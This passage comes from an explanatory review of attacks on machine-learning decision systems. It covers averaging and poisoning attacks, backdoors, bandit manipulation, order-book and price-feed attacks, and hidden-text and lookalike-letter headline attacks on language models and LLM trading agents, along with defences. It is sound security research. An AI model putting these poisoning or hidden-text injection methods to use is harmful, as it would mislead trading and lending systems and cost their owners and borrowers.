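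Raff and colleagues expect few attacks mainly because criminals usually have easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter a medical scan to fool a model, but editing the patient's record would be much simpler. An attacker who knows everything about a model has probably already broken into the company's computers and can do plenty of damage from there. Attackers with less knowledge succeed much less often. In one set of realistic tests they cite, attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

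Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that cheaper measures could have dealt with most of them. In one, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and collected $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or in-person registration rather than a better face-recognition model. They don't report how many attempts failed, so the case is evidence of biasing but not of control. Manipulation paid very well at the tax office, and they claim only that a robust model was not the best defence.

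The argument works well for a model that outsiders never touch, such as one that predicts how much stock a warehouse will need, and it also works where an attacker would first have to break in. But little direct evidence supports it. Raff and colleagues estimated the likelihood of each type of attack partly by judgment, and the shortage of known attacks is hard to interpret because so few firms look for them.

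They make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models many other firms use. Banks offer large rewards, governments face hostile states with enormous resources, and a widely used model gives an attacker many victims at once, as in the example of the twelve firms. They also expect the risk to grow, because as firms fix their ordinary security problems, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest attack left.

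In finance, the easiest attack often uses inputs the model already accepts. Someone who wants to mislead a trading program that reads the news can post a false report without breaking into anything. A loan applicant is entitled to send information to the lender's model, and changing that information may be the easiest way to get the loan. Raff and colleagues treat attacks as a small share of all cases, while in Hennessy and Goodhart's model everyone manipulates. Robust models would help little against false reports or false loan applications, since the model may be reading the false information correctly. Checking the report against a second source, or the applicant's income against tax records, would help more.

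Political manipulators also have alternatives to fooling a model, such as lobbying, advertising or bribing an official, and a company that wants a government contract may find a bribe more dependable. A foreign government, however, may accept a large financial loss for a small political advantage, and courts in the target country can rarely punish the attackers. Because the expected penalty is close to zero, attacks that would make no sense for a criminal can be worth trying.

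## From spoiling a result to choosing it: the theory

Someone who wants to bet on a forecast has a much harder job than someone who wants to discredit it, even when the system only takes an average. Both might send in the same kind of false data, but the bettor has to know what figure the forecast will give, while the other attacker can stop as soon as nobody trusts it.

### Moving an average

Suppose a system averages 100 reports to estimate a price. Honest people send 95 of them, with a mean of 10, and an attacker sends the other five. To spoil the estimate, the attacker can enter any huge number without knowing the other reports. Five reports of 1,000 raise the average to 59.5.

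To set the average at exactly 12, the attacker needs the 100 reports to add up to 1,200. The honest ones add up to 950, so the five false ones must add up to 250, or 50 each. In general, if the honest mean is m and the attacker wants an average of t, each false report must equal 20t − 19m.

An attacker who wrongly believes that the honest mean is 8 will enter 88 five times and get an average of 13.9. Each point of error about the honest mean moves the result by 0.95 points, so this attacker has biased the average without controlling it. If the system treats every report above 20 as 20, the attacker can't push the average past 10.5, however much he knows.

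| What the attacker does | Each false report | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a huge number | 1,000 | 59.5 |
| Aims for 12, knowing the honest mean | 50 | 12 |
| Aims for 12, believing the honest mean is 8 | 88 | 13.9 |
| Aims for 12, but the system caps reports at 20 | 20 | 10.5 |

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) study training in which many computers each propose a change to a model and a central server averages the proposals. They prove that anyone who controls one of these computers can set the average to any value, and that the same holds for any weighted sum that gives that computer a nonzero weight. The proof takes one line of algebra: the attacker subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from the desired result and divides by their own weight. In the example, with 99 honest reports, a single attacker would enter 210. Blanchard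 and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the other proposals and can send a number of any size. The last two rows of the table each remove one of those assumptions.

### What control requires

To control a decision, an attacker has to know how the system will respond, have enough influence over it, act at the right time, and profit before anyone corrects the result. Spoiling a decision requires only influence, and often less of it than control does.

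In the averaging example, the adversary needs to know only one number. The necessary knowledge is harder to get when the system keeps learning. Suppose a shop sells one item a day to a purchasing program that values the item at $1 and learns from experience whether buying is profitable. The shop can make the program decide to buy by charging 99 cents every day, because the program will learn over time that it earns a cent whenever it buys and nothing when it doesn't.

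*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves a general version of this. A no-regret learner is a program that, in the long run, does nearly as well as if it had always used its best single action. Under mild assumptions, someone playing repeatedly against such a program can earn almost as much per round as they would by publicly committing to their best strategy and letting the program respond. They can sometimes earn even more against some popular learning rules, which favour whichever action has earned most so far. Rules with a stricter guarantee prevent that extra gain. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lists related results for auctions and contracts.

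The shop needed to know that the program valued the item at $1. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They construct two games that look the same to the player but give the learner different payoffs. Whatever strategy the player uses, the player will lose a fixed amount per round against some no-regret learner in one of the two games. So knowing only that the other side learns well is not enough to steer it. They also show that an attacker who knows part of the learner's updating method can sometimes work out its payoffs by watching it, and then steer it.

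An attacker with accurate information can still miss the intended result by acting too early. They might correctly read the honest mean as 8 in the morning and enter 88, but then later reports lift the mean to 10. The best time to enter a number is just before the system stops taking reports, when the other numbers can no longer change. This favours whoever has the faster software, and Manheim notes that older and slower systems are therefore easier to exploit.

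How precise the attacker has to be depends on how he gets paid. If he holds a contract worth $100 for every point above 10, his mistake about the mean earns him $390 instead of $200. If the contract pays only when the average falls between 11.5 and 12.5, the same mistake earns him nothing. A simple decision rule makes control easier because many different results lead to the same decision. For example, a trading program that buys whenever the average exceeds 11 will buy at both 12 and 13.9.

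The attacker also has to profit before others correct the error. Share prices recovered in 2013 once the Associated Press hoax was exposed, so anyone who had bet on the fall had only minutes to close the bet.

### Medians and linked questions

The cap at 20 limited how much each report could change the result. Taking the median, the middle report when all are sorted by size, limits this further. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published about 800 guesses of the weight of an ox at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that a few guesses of a million pounds would not have changed the median.

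In the averaging example, the median of the 95 honest reports is the 48th smallest. Five enormous false reports move the median to halfway between the 50th and 51st honest reports, which is probably a tiny change. Blanchard and colleagues give the general rule that the median stays between two honest values as long as fewer than half of the reports are false. When each report contains many numbers, more elaborate rules can also tolerate any share of false reports below half. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives this as the best possible limit.

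Dietrich and List call the median non-manipulable when there is only one question, meaning that nobody can bring the result closer to their own sincere opinion by misreporting it. Someone who thinks the answer is 15 can't bring the median closer to 15 by reporting 1,000. But if a paid liar believes the answer is 9 and profits from a high one, a false report will still move the median up slightly, although it won't let him choose the result.

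The protection weakens when several questions depend on each other. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | Total output (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
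| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

The medians are inconsistent, because 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion, which is not the median for total output. Suppose the panel fixes this by multiplying the first two medians. Expert 2 believes that total output is higher than 2,756 billion, and can raise the panel's total by lying about output per worker. If Expert 2 reports a figure between 106,000 and 116,000, that figure becomes the median. Expert 2 can therefore control the total within a range, choosing any value from 2,756 to 3,016 billion, provided Expert 2 knows the other estimates.

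Changing the formula won't remove the problem entirely. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain one another like this, no rule can rule out manipulation and also accept all consistent opinions, give consistent answers, treat all experts alike and treat all competing answers alike. This proves only that an opportunity to manipulate will exist somewhere. It may be small, and the person who has it may not notice.

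### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Training a model is somewhat like taking an average. Each training example pulls the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in some direction, and in simple models training ends where the pulls balance. An attacker adds false examples to shift that balance. Let D be the honest data, P the false examples, and θ(D, P) the model trained on both. The attacker can choose P for three purposes.

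| Objective | The attacker chooses P so that θ(D, P) | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise error | makes as many mistakes as possible | Spoiling |
| Change chosen cases | gives a chosen answer for one case or group and stays accurate elsewhere | Biasing, or control if it works reliably |
| Reach a chosen model | comes as close as possible to a model θ* that the attacker has designed | Control |

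Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, call the first kind indiscriminate and the second targeted. To illustrate poisoning, they imagine a dishonest company sending spam that mentions a competitor's name until email filters learn to treat the competitor's real messages as spam.

Spoiling a modern model this way is hard. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) report in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that adding 3% false data lowered the accuracy of a network that reads handwritten digits by only 1.11 percentage points. Editing the network's parameters directly could lower its accuracy by about 25 points with an even smaller overall change to them. The network is therefore vulnerable to small changes in its parameters, but false training data is a weak way to make those changes.

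Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, take up the third objective. Their method begins with a target model and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the honest data plus the false examples so far.
2. Find the possible example on which this model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
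3. Add that example to the data.

Each false example raises the current model's loss more than the target's, so training moves toward the target. Suya and colleagues prove that after T false examples, the largest remaining gap in loss between the two models is at most (a(T) + L* − L)/(γT). Here L* is the target's total loss on the honest data, L is the total loss of the honestly trained model, and γ is a constant for the task. The term a(T) grows only logarithmically, so the gap shrinks toward zero. A target is easier to reach when it fits the honest data almost as well as the honestly trained model does.

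They also prove that the attacker must add a minimum number of false examples. With fewer, some other model will fit the combined data better than the target does, and training will produce that model instead.

In one experiment, Suya and colleagues used US census records to train a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. They picked a group of low-income people, all of whom a model trained on honest data classified correctly, and a target model that classified all of them as high-income. Adding 1,866 false examples to the training data, about 12% as many as the honest ones, cut the model's accuracy on the group from 100% to 0.5%. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than about 1,667 false examples. Suya and colleagues chose the decision beforehand and got it almost every time, which meets the definition of control except that nobody stood to gain from it.

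The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The attacker is assumed to know all the honest data and the training procedure, and to be able to add any example with any label but not delete existing ones. Nobody is assumed to screen the data. The loss must also be convex, which roughly means that it has a single lowest point. This is true of many simple models used in industry but not of neural networks.

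How much false data the attacker needs depends on the type of model, and Lu and colleagues find a division much like the one between capped and uncapped averages. In least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, one extreme example can pull without limit. An attacker who can enter any number can therefore reach any target with any share of false data, however small. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the pull of each false example in the direction that matters can't exceed about 0.28. If the honest examples pull away from the target with an average strength of 0.014, the attacker needs at least 0.014/0.28, or 5%, as many false examples as there are honest ones. Below that threshold, nobody can reach the target, no matter how cleverly they design the examples. (For some targets the threshold is zero.)

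Poisoning is easier for attackers who don't mind which group they affect. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many false examples it took to make a model misclassify at least half of a chosen group. Nearly every group was vulnerable when the two classes overlapped heavily in the data, but the difficulty varied a great deal between groups when the classes were far apart. The best predictor of difficulty was how much worse a model that misclassified the group fitted the honest data. Rose and colleagues found it hard to describe in general which kinds of people are at risk, so an attacker with a particular group in mind may not know in advance whether it is easy to target.

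Cinà and colleagues describe an easier way to get control, called a backdoor, which requires almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker marks some training examples and labels them with the answer he wants, then later puts the same mark on a case to get that answer. The screws in Lohn's story about the tank oil shipments serve as such a mark. But the attacker must be able to mark both the training data and any case he wants to change.

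### Using the victim's own optimisation

Many systems search for the best of several options, and an attacker can use that search to make them choose the option the attacker wants. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that repeatedly pick an option and learn from the results, such as one that decides which article a news site shows. Suppose three articles have true average reader scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and an attacker who can alter the recorded scores wants the site to show the third.

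The attacker needs to alter much less if he lowers the scores of the other two articles whenever the site shows them. If he raised the third article's score instead, he would have to do so every time the site showed it. With the other scores lowered, the site soon shows mostly the third article, and he has to act only on the rare occasions when it tests the others again. Jun and colleagues prove that the total alteration grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to a million increases it by only about half.

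The attacker still has to know how much to subtract. If he always takes off 0.3, the best article still scores 0.6 and the site keeps showing it. Jun and colleagues solve this with an attack that estimates the gap from the scores as they come in and adds a safety margin. Randomness in the scores requires a wider margin, and so larger changes to the scores. They tested the attack in simulations against two common algorithms, with an attacker who could see every choice and change every score. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) considers an attacker who doesn't know the victim's algorithm, and notes that forcing a target that is the worst option in every round requires large changes.

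An attacker may not need to falsify anything. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes cases in which one party arranges the available options knowing how another will choose among them. In the simplest model, a regulator cares about a goal G but chooses by a measure M = G + X, where X raises the measure but is irrelevant to G. The party arranging the options has its own goal, H, and favours situations in which H × X is high.

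Suppose an agency funds the 50 highest-scoring of 100 grant applications. Half of the applications are well written, which lifts their scores enough to win. A software company can give its product to 50 applicants. If it picks them at random, about 25 of the funded projects will use the product. If it gives the product only to the good writers, all 50 will. Either way, 50 applications use the product, so the company gains nothing from targeting the good writers until the agency makes its choice. Manheim later called this **optimisation theft**.

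In Manheim's model of **adversarial optimisation**, the adversary instead exploits errors in the victim's measurements. A buyer wants something of high value but sees only an estimate of that value. The size of the error depends on a second quantity, which the seller knows and the buyer ignores. Imagine 100 bonds, each worth 10. If the buyer's estimates have a typical error of 1, the highest will be about 12.5. If the seller instead offers 100 bonds that are also worth 10 but harder to value, with a typical error of 4, the highest estimate will be about 20. The buyer who picks the top-rated bond gets something worth 10 either way, but may pay far more for it. The overestimate grows with the number of bonds the buyer compares. With only ten of the harder bonds to choose from, the highest estimate would be about 16.

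### False evidence and missing evidence

In Manheim's model of **input spoofing**, an opponent creates false events, and the victim learns the wrong pattern from them. The five false reports are a small example. In **input filtering**, the opponent hides true events instead.

Hiding evidence can work where forging it is impossible. Suppose the system accepts only reports with a secure signature, so the attacker can't add any but can still stop some honest people from reporting. If he silences 19 people whose reports average 2, the remaining 76 reports add up to 912 and average exactly 12. All are genuine, and a cap at 20 makes no difference. The median also gives less protection than it did against the five forgeries. If the 19 missing reports were the lowest, the median moves up by more than nine places in the original order, compared with two and a half for the forgeries.

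A business that can't fake reviews from verified buyers could filter them instead, by offering refunds to unhappy customers before they write anything. But the attacker has to know which reports to remove, and he can never move the average above the highest genuine report. He also needed 19 removals to match the effect of five forgeries.

Manheim's last category, **goal co-option**, covers attackers who have taken over the computer itself. Their surest option is to replace the output, since someone who overwrites the average with 12 doesn't need to know the honest mean. If they change the system's objective instead, the change may have effects that nobody can foresee until the system is running, so it could easily spoil decisions they meant to control.

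### Does control follow from spoiling?

An attacker who can spoil a system has some influence over it, but may not be able to choose its results. For example, someone who cuts off its data can make its results worthless without controlling what they are. The attacker can choose the result, however, if the system has a known fallback. If a trading program sells all its holdings whenever its data feed fails, an attacker can make it sell by cutting the feed. A yes-or-no system is also perfectly predictable if it is always wrong, but not if it is wrong at random.

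*Noise* prevents an attacker from choosing an exact result when he can't see the other reports. Suppose he knows that honest reports should average 10, but individual reports have a standard deviation of 5. If he aims for an average of 12, he will land within half a point of it about 70% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20, he will do so only about 20% of the time. But if he only needs to push the average above 11, he can allow for the noise by aiming higher. Even with a standard deviation of 20, he can submit five reports of 110, aiming for an average of 15, and succeed about 98% of the time. Noise alone therefore stops him only when the target is narrow or a cap prevents him from aiming high enough.

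*Retraining* helps when the system changes faster than the attacker can learn about it. Cinà and colleagues describe a poisoning attack meant to make a model misclassify one chosen image. The attacker adds false training examples, altered to resemble that image in the model's internal representation. Updating the part of the model that produces this representation removes the resemblance, and the attack fails.

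Testing an attack can also warn the defender. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who practises a strategy against an opponent that may be learning to counter it. The player wants a strategy that wins with probability at least q. The strategy initially wins with probability q + Δ, and the player accepts a chance ε of relying on it after its win probability has fallen below q. Lyu and Xu prove that the player needs on the order of q(1 − q)/(εΔ²) practice rounds.

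Suppose a fraudster wants a trick that works 60% of the time, has one that now works 80%, and accepts a 5% risk of error. The formula gives 0.24/(0.05 × 0.04), or 120 trials. The trick's success rate must also drop by no more than about 0.17 percentage points per trial, or it will fall below 60% before the testing ends. If the trick starts at 70%, the fraudster needs 480 trials. He must also stop testing at an unpredictable time, because an opponent who could foresee it would fix the weakness just then. Lyu and Xu assume an opponent who sees every attempt and can respond at the worst moment for the fraudster, so a bank that never examines failed attempts is much easier to beat.

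Retraining can also help the attacker. Poisoned data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, so a firm that retrains every night on unchecked data gives an attacker a new chance every day.

*Rival attackers* can ruin each other's calculations. Suppose a second attacker adds five reports, making 105 in total, and neither attacker knows about the other. If one aims for an average of 12 by entering 50 in each of his reports, and the other aims for 8 by entering −30 in each of his, the average returns to 10. If both aim for 12, the average is 13.8. But if one of them can see everyone else's reports before entering his own, he can again set the average he wants.

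Theorists have paid more attention to one attacker facing one victim than to larger groups. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, an early version of his list, Manheim writes that more complicated failures may exist among three or more parties. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which someone facing two learning programs earns less than the amount Deng and colleagues showed is guaranteed against one. Programs can also push each other to results that nobody chose. Manheim describes two Amazon sellers whose programs each set a price based on the other's, which drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

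*Detection* forces the attacker to send reports that look honest. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a system that gives less weight to people whose ratings stray too far from its own estimate. Suppose honest ratings differ from this estimate by σ on average. A false rater who wants to keep his influence must then stay within σ of the estimate on average. Since the estimate itself is typically off by σ, his ratings can be at most 2σ from the truth on average.

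If σ is 4, each false report in the averaging example can be at most 8 points too high. Five of them would raise the average by at most 0.4, and an attacker who wanted to raise it by 2 would need a quarter of all the reports. The paper concludes that such an attacker is effectively harmless. That is true if he needs a large change, but a small bias may be worth a lot to someone with a large financial stake in the result. On a contract that pays $1 million per point, 0.4 points is worth $400,000.

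## Laboratory and simulation studies of trading and lending systems

Most experiments on trading systems are backtests, in which researchers replay old market data and record what a system would have done. To test an attack, they change something in the replay, such as a headline or a few prices, and compare the outcome with an unaltered run. Backtests are cheap, legal and easy to repeat. But they make attacks easier than they would be in a real market, because the attacker can often see the model, the false data always reaches it, and nobody else reacts to the attack.

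The earliest studies, from 2018 to 2021, used price data or loan records and fairly small models. More recent studies test attacks on language models that read the news or run the whole trading process.

### Orders and prices

A stock exchange publishes an order book, which lists the current offers to buy and sell at each price. Anyone can change the book by placing an order, so traders can alter the data that a rival's model learns from. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) trained models on the order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model took one minute of the book as input, reduced to an average price weighted by order size, and predicted whether that average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34%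 to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That edge is small, but profitable models usually beat simple guesses by only a few percentage points.

In the first attack, the attacker knew the model and chose his early orders after seeing the whole minute in advance, which would be impossible in real trading. Any wrong prediction counted as a success. The attack reduced the most accurate Ford model's accuracy from 37% to about 7%, with orders that needed about $24,000 of capital and made up 0.4% of the shares in the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered the same model's accuracy by only 3.4 points.

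In the second, more realistic attack, Goldblum and colleagues used past data to prepare one fixed sequence of orders intended to push a model toward a chosen prediction. They tested it on later data and on models it was not designed for, counting only cases where the model had been right and the right answer was not the attacker's target. Depending on the model, the sequence changed the prediction to the target in 9.5% to 40% of these cases, with orders that made up about 1% of the book. This is biasing, because the attack shifted predictions toward the target but failed in most cases.

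Some of the computed orders looked a lot like spoofing, a trick human traders already used, although nobody had programmed the attack to imitate it. The attack hardly worked on Nvidia, which had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume and whose shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford. A small budget buys few Nvidia shares, so the attacker could adjust the average only in coarse steps.

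Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, assumed a more powerful attacker who could alter prices on their way from a broker to a trading program. The attacker either was the broker or had broken into the broker's systems or the connection. The targets were three neural networks that used 25 minutes of one-minute data on S&P 500 shares to predict whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. On unaltered test data, their predictions were correct about 66% to 68% of the time.

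Prices move too fast for an attacker to compute a new change for each moment. Nehemya and colleagues therefore prepared a single pattern of small price changes in advance, using 120 samples from three days in January 2018, and added it to data from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or roughly 4 cents on a $141 share. They were meant to make the networks always predict a rise, and on average the networks did so more than 92% of the time. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of rise predictions by no more than two points.

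The 92% figure overstates the attack's effect, because half of the test cases were rises and a reasonable model would predict a rise about half the time without interference. Still, a network that almost always predicts a rise is right only about half the time on such data, and the attacker knows which way it will err. The attacker also didn't need to know which network was in use. On IBM and Apple shares, a pattern made for one network worked on the others 93% to 95% of the time, although this was probably because all three used the same code to prepare their data.

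The attacker specified the prediction beforehand and got it nearly every time, which meets most of the requirements for control. But Nehemya and colleagues didn't simulate the trades that would follow or work out who would gain from them, so the result counts as strong biasing rather than full control. The pattern also worked least well in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when share prices fell sharply. An attack prepared in a calm market can apparently be less effective in a turbulent one.

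The researchers tested two defences. The first was a detector trained to spot altered data. Even with the unrealistic advantage of seeing the attacker's exact pattern, one version missed the altered data and another raised too many false alarms to be useful. The second defence was to retrain the network on altered examples. When these made up 40% of the retraining data, the network predicted a rise in about 70% of attacked cases instead of more than 90%, but its accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%, which cut its advantage over a coin toss by about half.

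They also suggested, but did not test, buying the same data from several brokers and discarding whatever doesn't match. An attacker would then have to alter every feed in the same way. Buying several feeds costs more, and even unaltered feeds differ slightly because of errors and delays, so a very fast trader might prefer to risk relying on one. Regulators can make the same comparison afterwards, when speed doesn't matter.

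### A lender's training data

An attacker can corrupt a lender's model before it is used by tampering with its training data. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied this kind of poisoning in linear regression. One of their three data sets came from Lending Club, an online platform through which individuals lent money to each other. The model learned to predict a loan's interest rate from details such as its size and the borrower's state and credit lines.

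The attacker could add false loans that made up as much as 20% of the training data. He chose each loan's details and interest rate but had to keep every number within the normal range. In the strongest version of the attack, he also knew the training data and the learning method. He aimed to make predictions worse for everybody (spoiling, the first of the three poisoning objectives in the previous section), so the study can't give evidence about the other two.

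With 20% false loans, the best attack on a Lasso model produced a mean squared error of 0.0376, compared with 0.027 for an earlier method that Jagielski and colleagues used for comparison. Interest rates were scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The square root of 0.0376 is 0.19, so a typical prediction was wrong by about a fifth of the range. If rates ran from 5% to 25%, that would be almost four percentage points. Some of this error arose because the loan data never fitted a straight line well, even without the attack. The attacks did more damage on data that did fit well.

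The attacker did not need to know much. False loans designed from a substitute set of records did at least as much damage as ones designed from the real training data. A much faster attack using only general statistics of the data and limited access to the model beat the best slow attack by 11% in one test on the loans. This fits the theory that spoiling a model's decisions takes far less knowledge than controlling them.

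Getting the false loans into the records would be harder. If a lender trained on all 887,383 loans in Lending Club's full data set, an attacker would have to add about 222,000 false ones to make up 20% of the training data. An attacker who took out real loans to do this would also not control the recorded interest rate, because the platform enters it. An insider or a company that sells loan data is a more plausible attacker.

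Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, called TRIM, which works as follows:

1. Train a model on a random selection of records, as many as there are honest ones.
2. Use the model to predict every record, and keep the same number of records with the smallest errors.
3. Train again on those, and repeat until the error stops changing.

TRIM may keep some false records, but only those close enough to the genuine ones to do little harm. In all the tests on ridge regression and Lasso, it brought the error to within 1% of its level without poisoning. Older methods for dealing with outliers did much worse, and some increased the error, because the attacker's records did not look like outliers.

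TRIM needs the number of false records as an input, and a real lender would have to guess it. A lender that assumed 20% when the true figure was zero would discard the 20% of borrower records that the model fits worst, probably including those of many honest people with unusual finances. Jagielski and colleagues also did not test TRIM against an attacker who wants cheap loans for one group and leaves predictions for everyone else unchanged. That attacker's false records might fit the final model quite well, and TRIM would then keep them.

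### Headlines that people and software read differently

Researchers were altering financial text to fool models before chatbots became popular. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes a 2022 experiment on three academic models that predicted share prices partly from Twitter. The attacker reposted a well-known person's tweet after replacing one word with a near-synonym chosen to reverse the model's prediction. This required no access to an investor's model or data. A simulated $10,000 portfolio shrank to $7,000 over two years without the attack and to $3,800 with it. This too is spoiling, because the larger loss alone does not show that anyone could have predicted the portfolio's trades.

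Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured the cost of a much smaller intrusion. Their trading system combined a price forecast with headline scores from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. The system averaged the scores over seven days and made at most one decision per share per day. In a simulation that included trading costs, it started with $1 million to trade shares in ten large US companies. From February 2024 to April 2025 it earned 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

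The attacker can alter headlines about one company on one day, before they reach the system. He might be a dishonest editor or someone who has broken into a publisher's website. He knows that the system trades this company's shares and scores headlines, but he doesn't know its models or its other holdings. His changes must be invisible to human readers, and he has two ways of making them:

- *Lookalike letters.* He replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the system can't tell which company the headline is about and ignores it.
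- *Hidden text.* He adds negative words that a web page conceals from human readers but that software still reads.

Lookalike letters worked on 5,957 of 6,012 headlines, or 99%. Hidden text reversed the sentiment of about 66% (Rizvani and colleagues round this to 67% in their introduction). The 66% excludes headlines that were already negative and became more negative.

To measure the financial damage, the researchers reran the whole 14 months about 8,000 times. Each run used one of the two methods to alter the headlines for a different company or day and left everything else unchanged. Lookalike letters lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and hidden text lowered it by 3.18. The 17.7-point figure in the abstract comes from the single worst choice of company and day.

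| Run (lookalike letters) | Return over 14 months | Profit on $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.22% | $192,200 |
| Average attack | 15.55% | $155,500 |
| Worst for the victim: Tesla, 28 February 2024 | 1.52% | $15,200 |
| Best for the victim: Nvidia, 29 February 2024 | 23.80% | $238,000 |

One day's headlines can matter this much because each trade affects the next. If the system misses a purchase, it has more cash the next day and may buy something else, which changes what it can afford the day after. Both extreme results came from the first month of the test, which left more than a year for the difference to grow.

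Hiding a headline and turning it negative had the same worst case, with the same loss on the same company and day. The loss therefore probably depended more on which trade the attacker disrupted than on how he did it, and he could not have known in February 2024 that this trade would matter so much. Luck may also explain part of the average loss. If the untouched run happened to be lucky, almost any disturbance would tend to make the result worse. Comparing the attacks with random errors, such as a few missing headlines, would help show whether this was the case.

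This attacker can lower the victim's return but can't choose its trades. Hidden text pushes the sentiment score in a chosen direction, so it biases the language model. But the decision to buy, sell or hold also depends on a price forecast and a week of other headlines, and the attacker knows neither. About 23% of the hidden-text runs did not reduce the return at all, so he can't be sure of doing harm. For the trading system as a whole, both attacks are therefore spoiling, and they would suit a saboteur much better than a speculator.

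The system's owner might never notice the attack, because the system usually still makes money. The owner sees a return of 15.5% and has no way of knowing that it would have been 19.2% without the attack.

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other language models, all from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, matched 88% of the altered headlines to the right company, down from 97%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, and FinBERT's from 90% to 1%. With o3, an attack changed the final return by only 0.5 points on average.

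Without an attack, the system earned 16.8% with o3, the more robust model, and 19.2% with FinBERT. Choosing o3 therefore gives up 2.4 points of return but reduces the loss from an attack with lookalike letters by about 3.2 points. On these figures, o3 is the better choice only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months is above roughly 75%. Few traders would estimate the chance to be that high, which supports Raff and colleagues' argument that robust models are often not worth their cost.

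A simple filter that changes the lookalike letters back needs far fewer resources. The one Rizvani and colleagues wrote stopped that attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could switch to other symbols, but would have to find out which ones the filter misses. Many systems may lack this protection, since none of the four popular web-reading libraries the team checked corrected lookalike letters. Only one removed hidden text.

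They also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, about half of them quantitative researchers. Asked whether manipulated news could lead an AI system to a wrong trading decision, 15 called it somewhat realistic, nine very realistic and two not realistic, and one was unsure. These answers are opinions about a scenario, not reports of attacks. The 27 were among 83 people the researchers had contacted privately, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The answers about news sources may be more useful, since 16 of the 27 said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news their industry uses. Rizvani and colleagues think an attack inside such a provider is unlikely, though a headline altered at its source might still pass through one.

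A filter for strange characters would not stop an attack that uses ordinary words. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ChameleonAttack, which searches for wording that misleads the model and then turns it into natural-sounding text. The paper reports a 93.4% success rate against financial language models such as FinBERT on standard tests, including a collection of financial sentences labelled by sentiment. This is evidence of spoiling in a sentiment model, though the runs with hidden text showed that a reversed score can leave a portfolio worse off, better off or unchanged.

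### Trading agents

An AI trading agent can respond to false news in more ways than a program that turns each headline into a number, because it can look for more information, change its plan and decide how much to bet. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared an adaptive agent, which decides which tools to use and when, with a procedural agent, which always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each began with $5,000 and traded shares of about 100 large technology and other companies from the NASDAQ-100 index during one October, with no trading fees.

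In the main news test, Yan and colleagues left the prices alone and fed the agents a coordinated series of invented crises and breakthroughs. The adaptive agent gave these results:

| | No news | True news | False news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for the month | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Volatility (annualised swings in value) | 13.7% | 30.2% | 18.5% |
| Most it ever held in one company | 39% | 80% | 77% |

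False news cut the agent's return by more than half, but the agent took its biggest risk when all the news was true, putting up to 80% of its money into one company. If an agent bets this heavily on a single story, a manipulator can have a large effect with one successful lie.

The procedural agent earned 5.83% when given false news and never held more than 19% in one company. Yan and colleagues attribute this to its fixed stages rather than any ability to recognise false news. It also had only 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the adaptive agent under the same attack, so most of its money was not exposed to the attack. Limiting how much an agent can invest may protect its owner as well as a more capable model would, but it also limits profit in good months.

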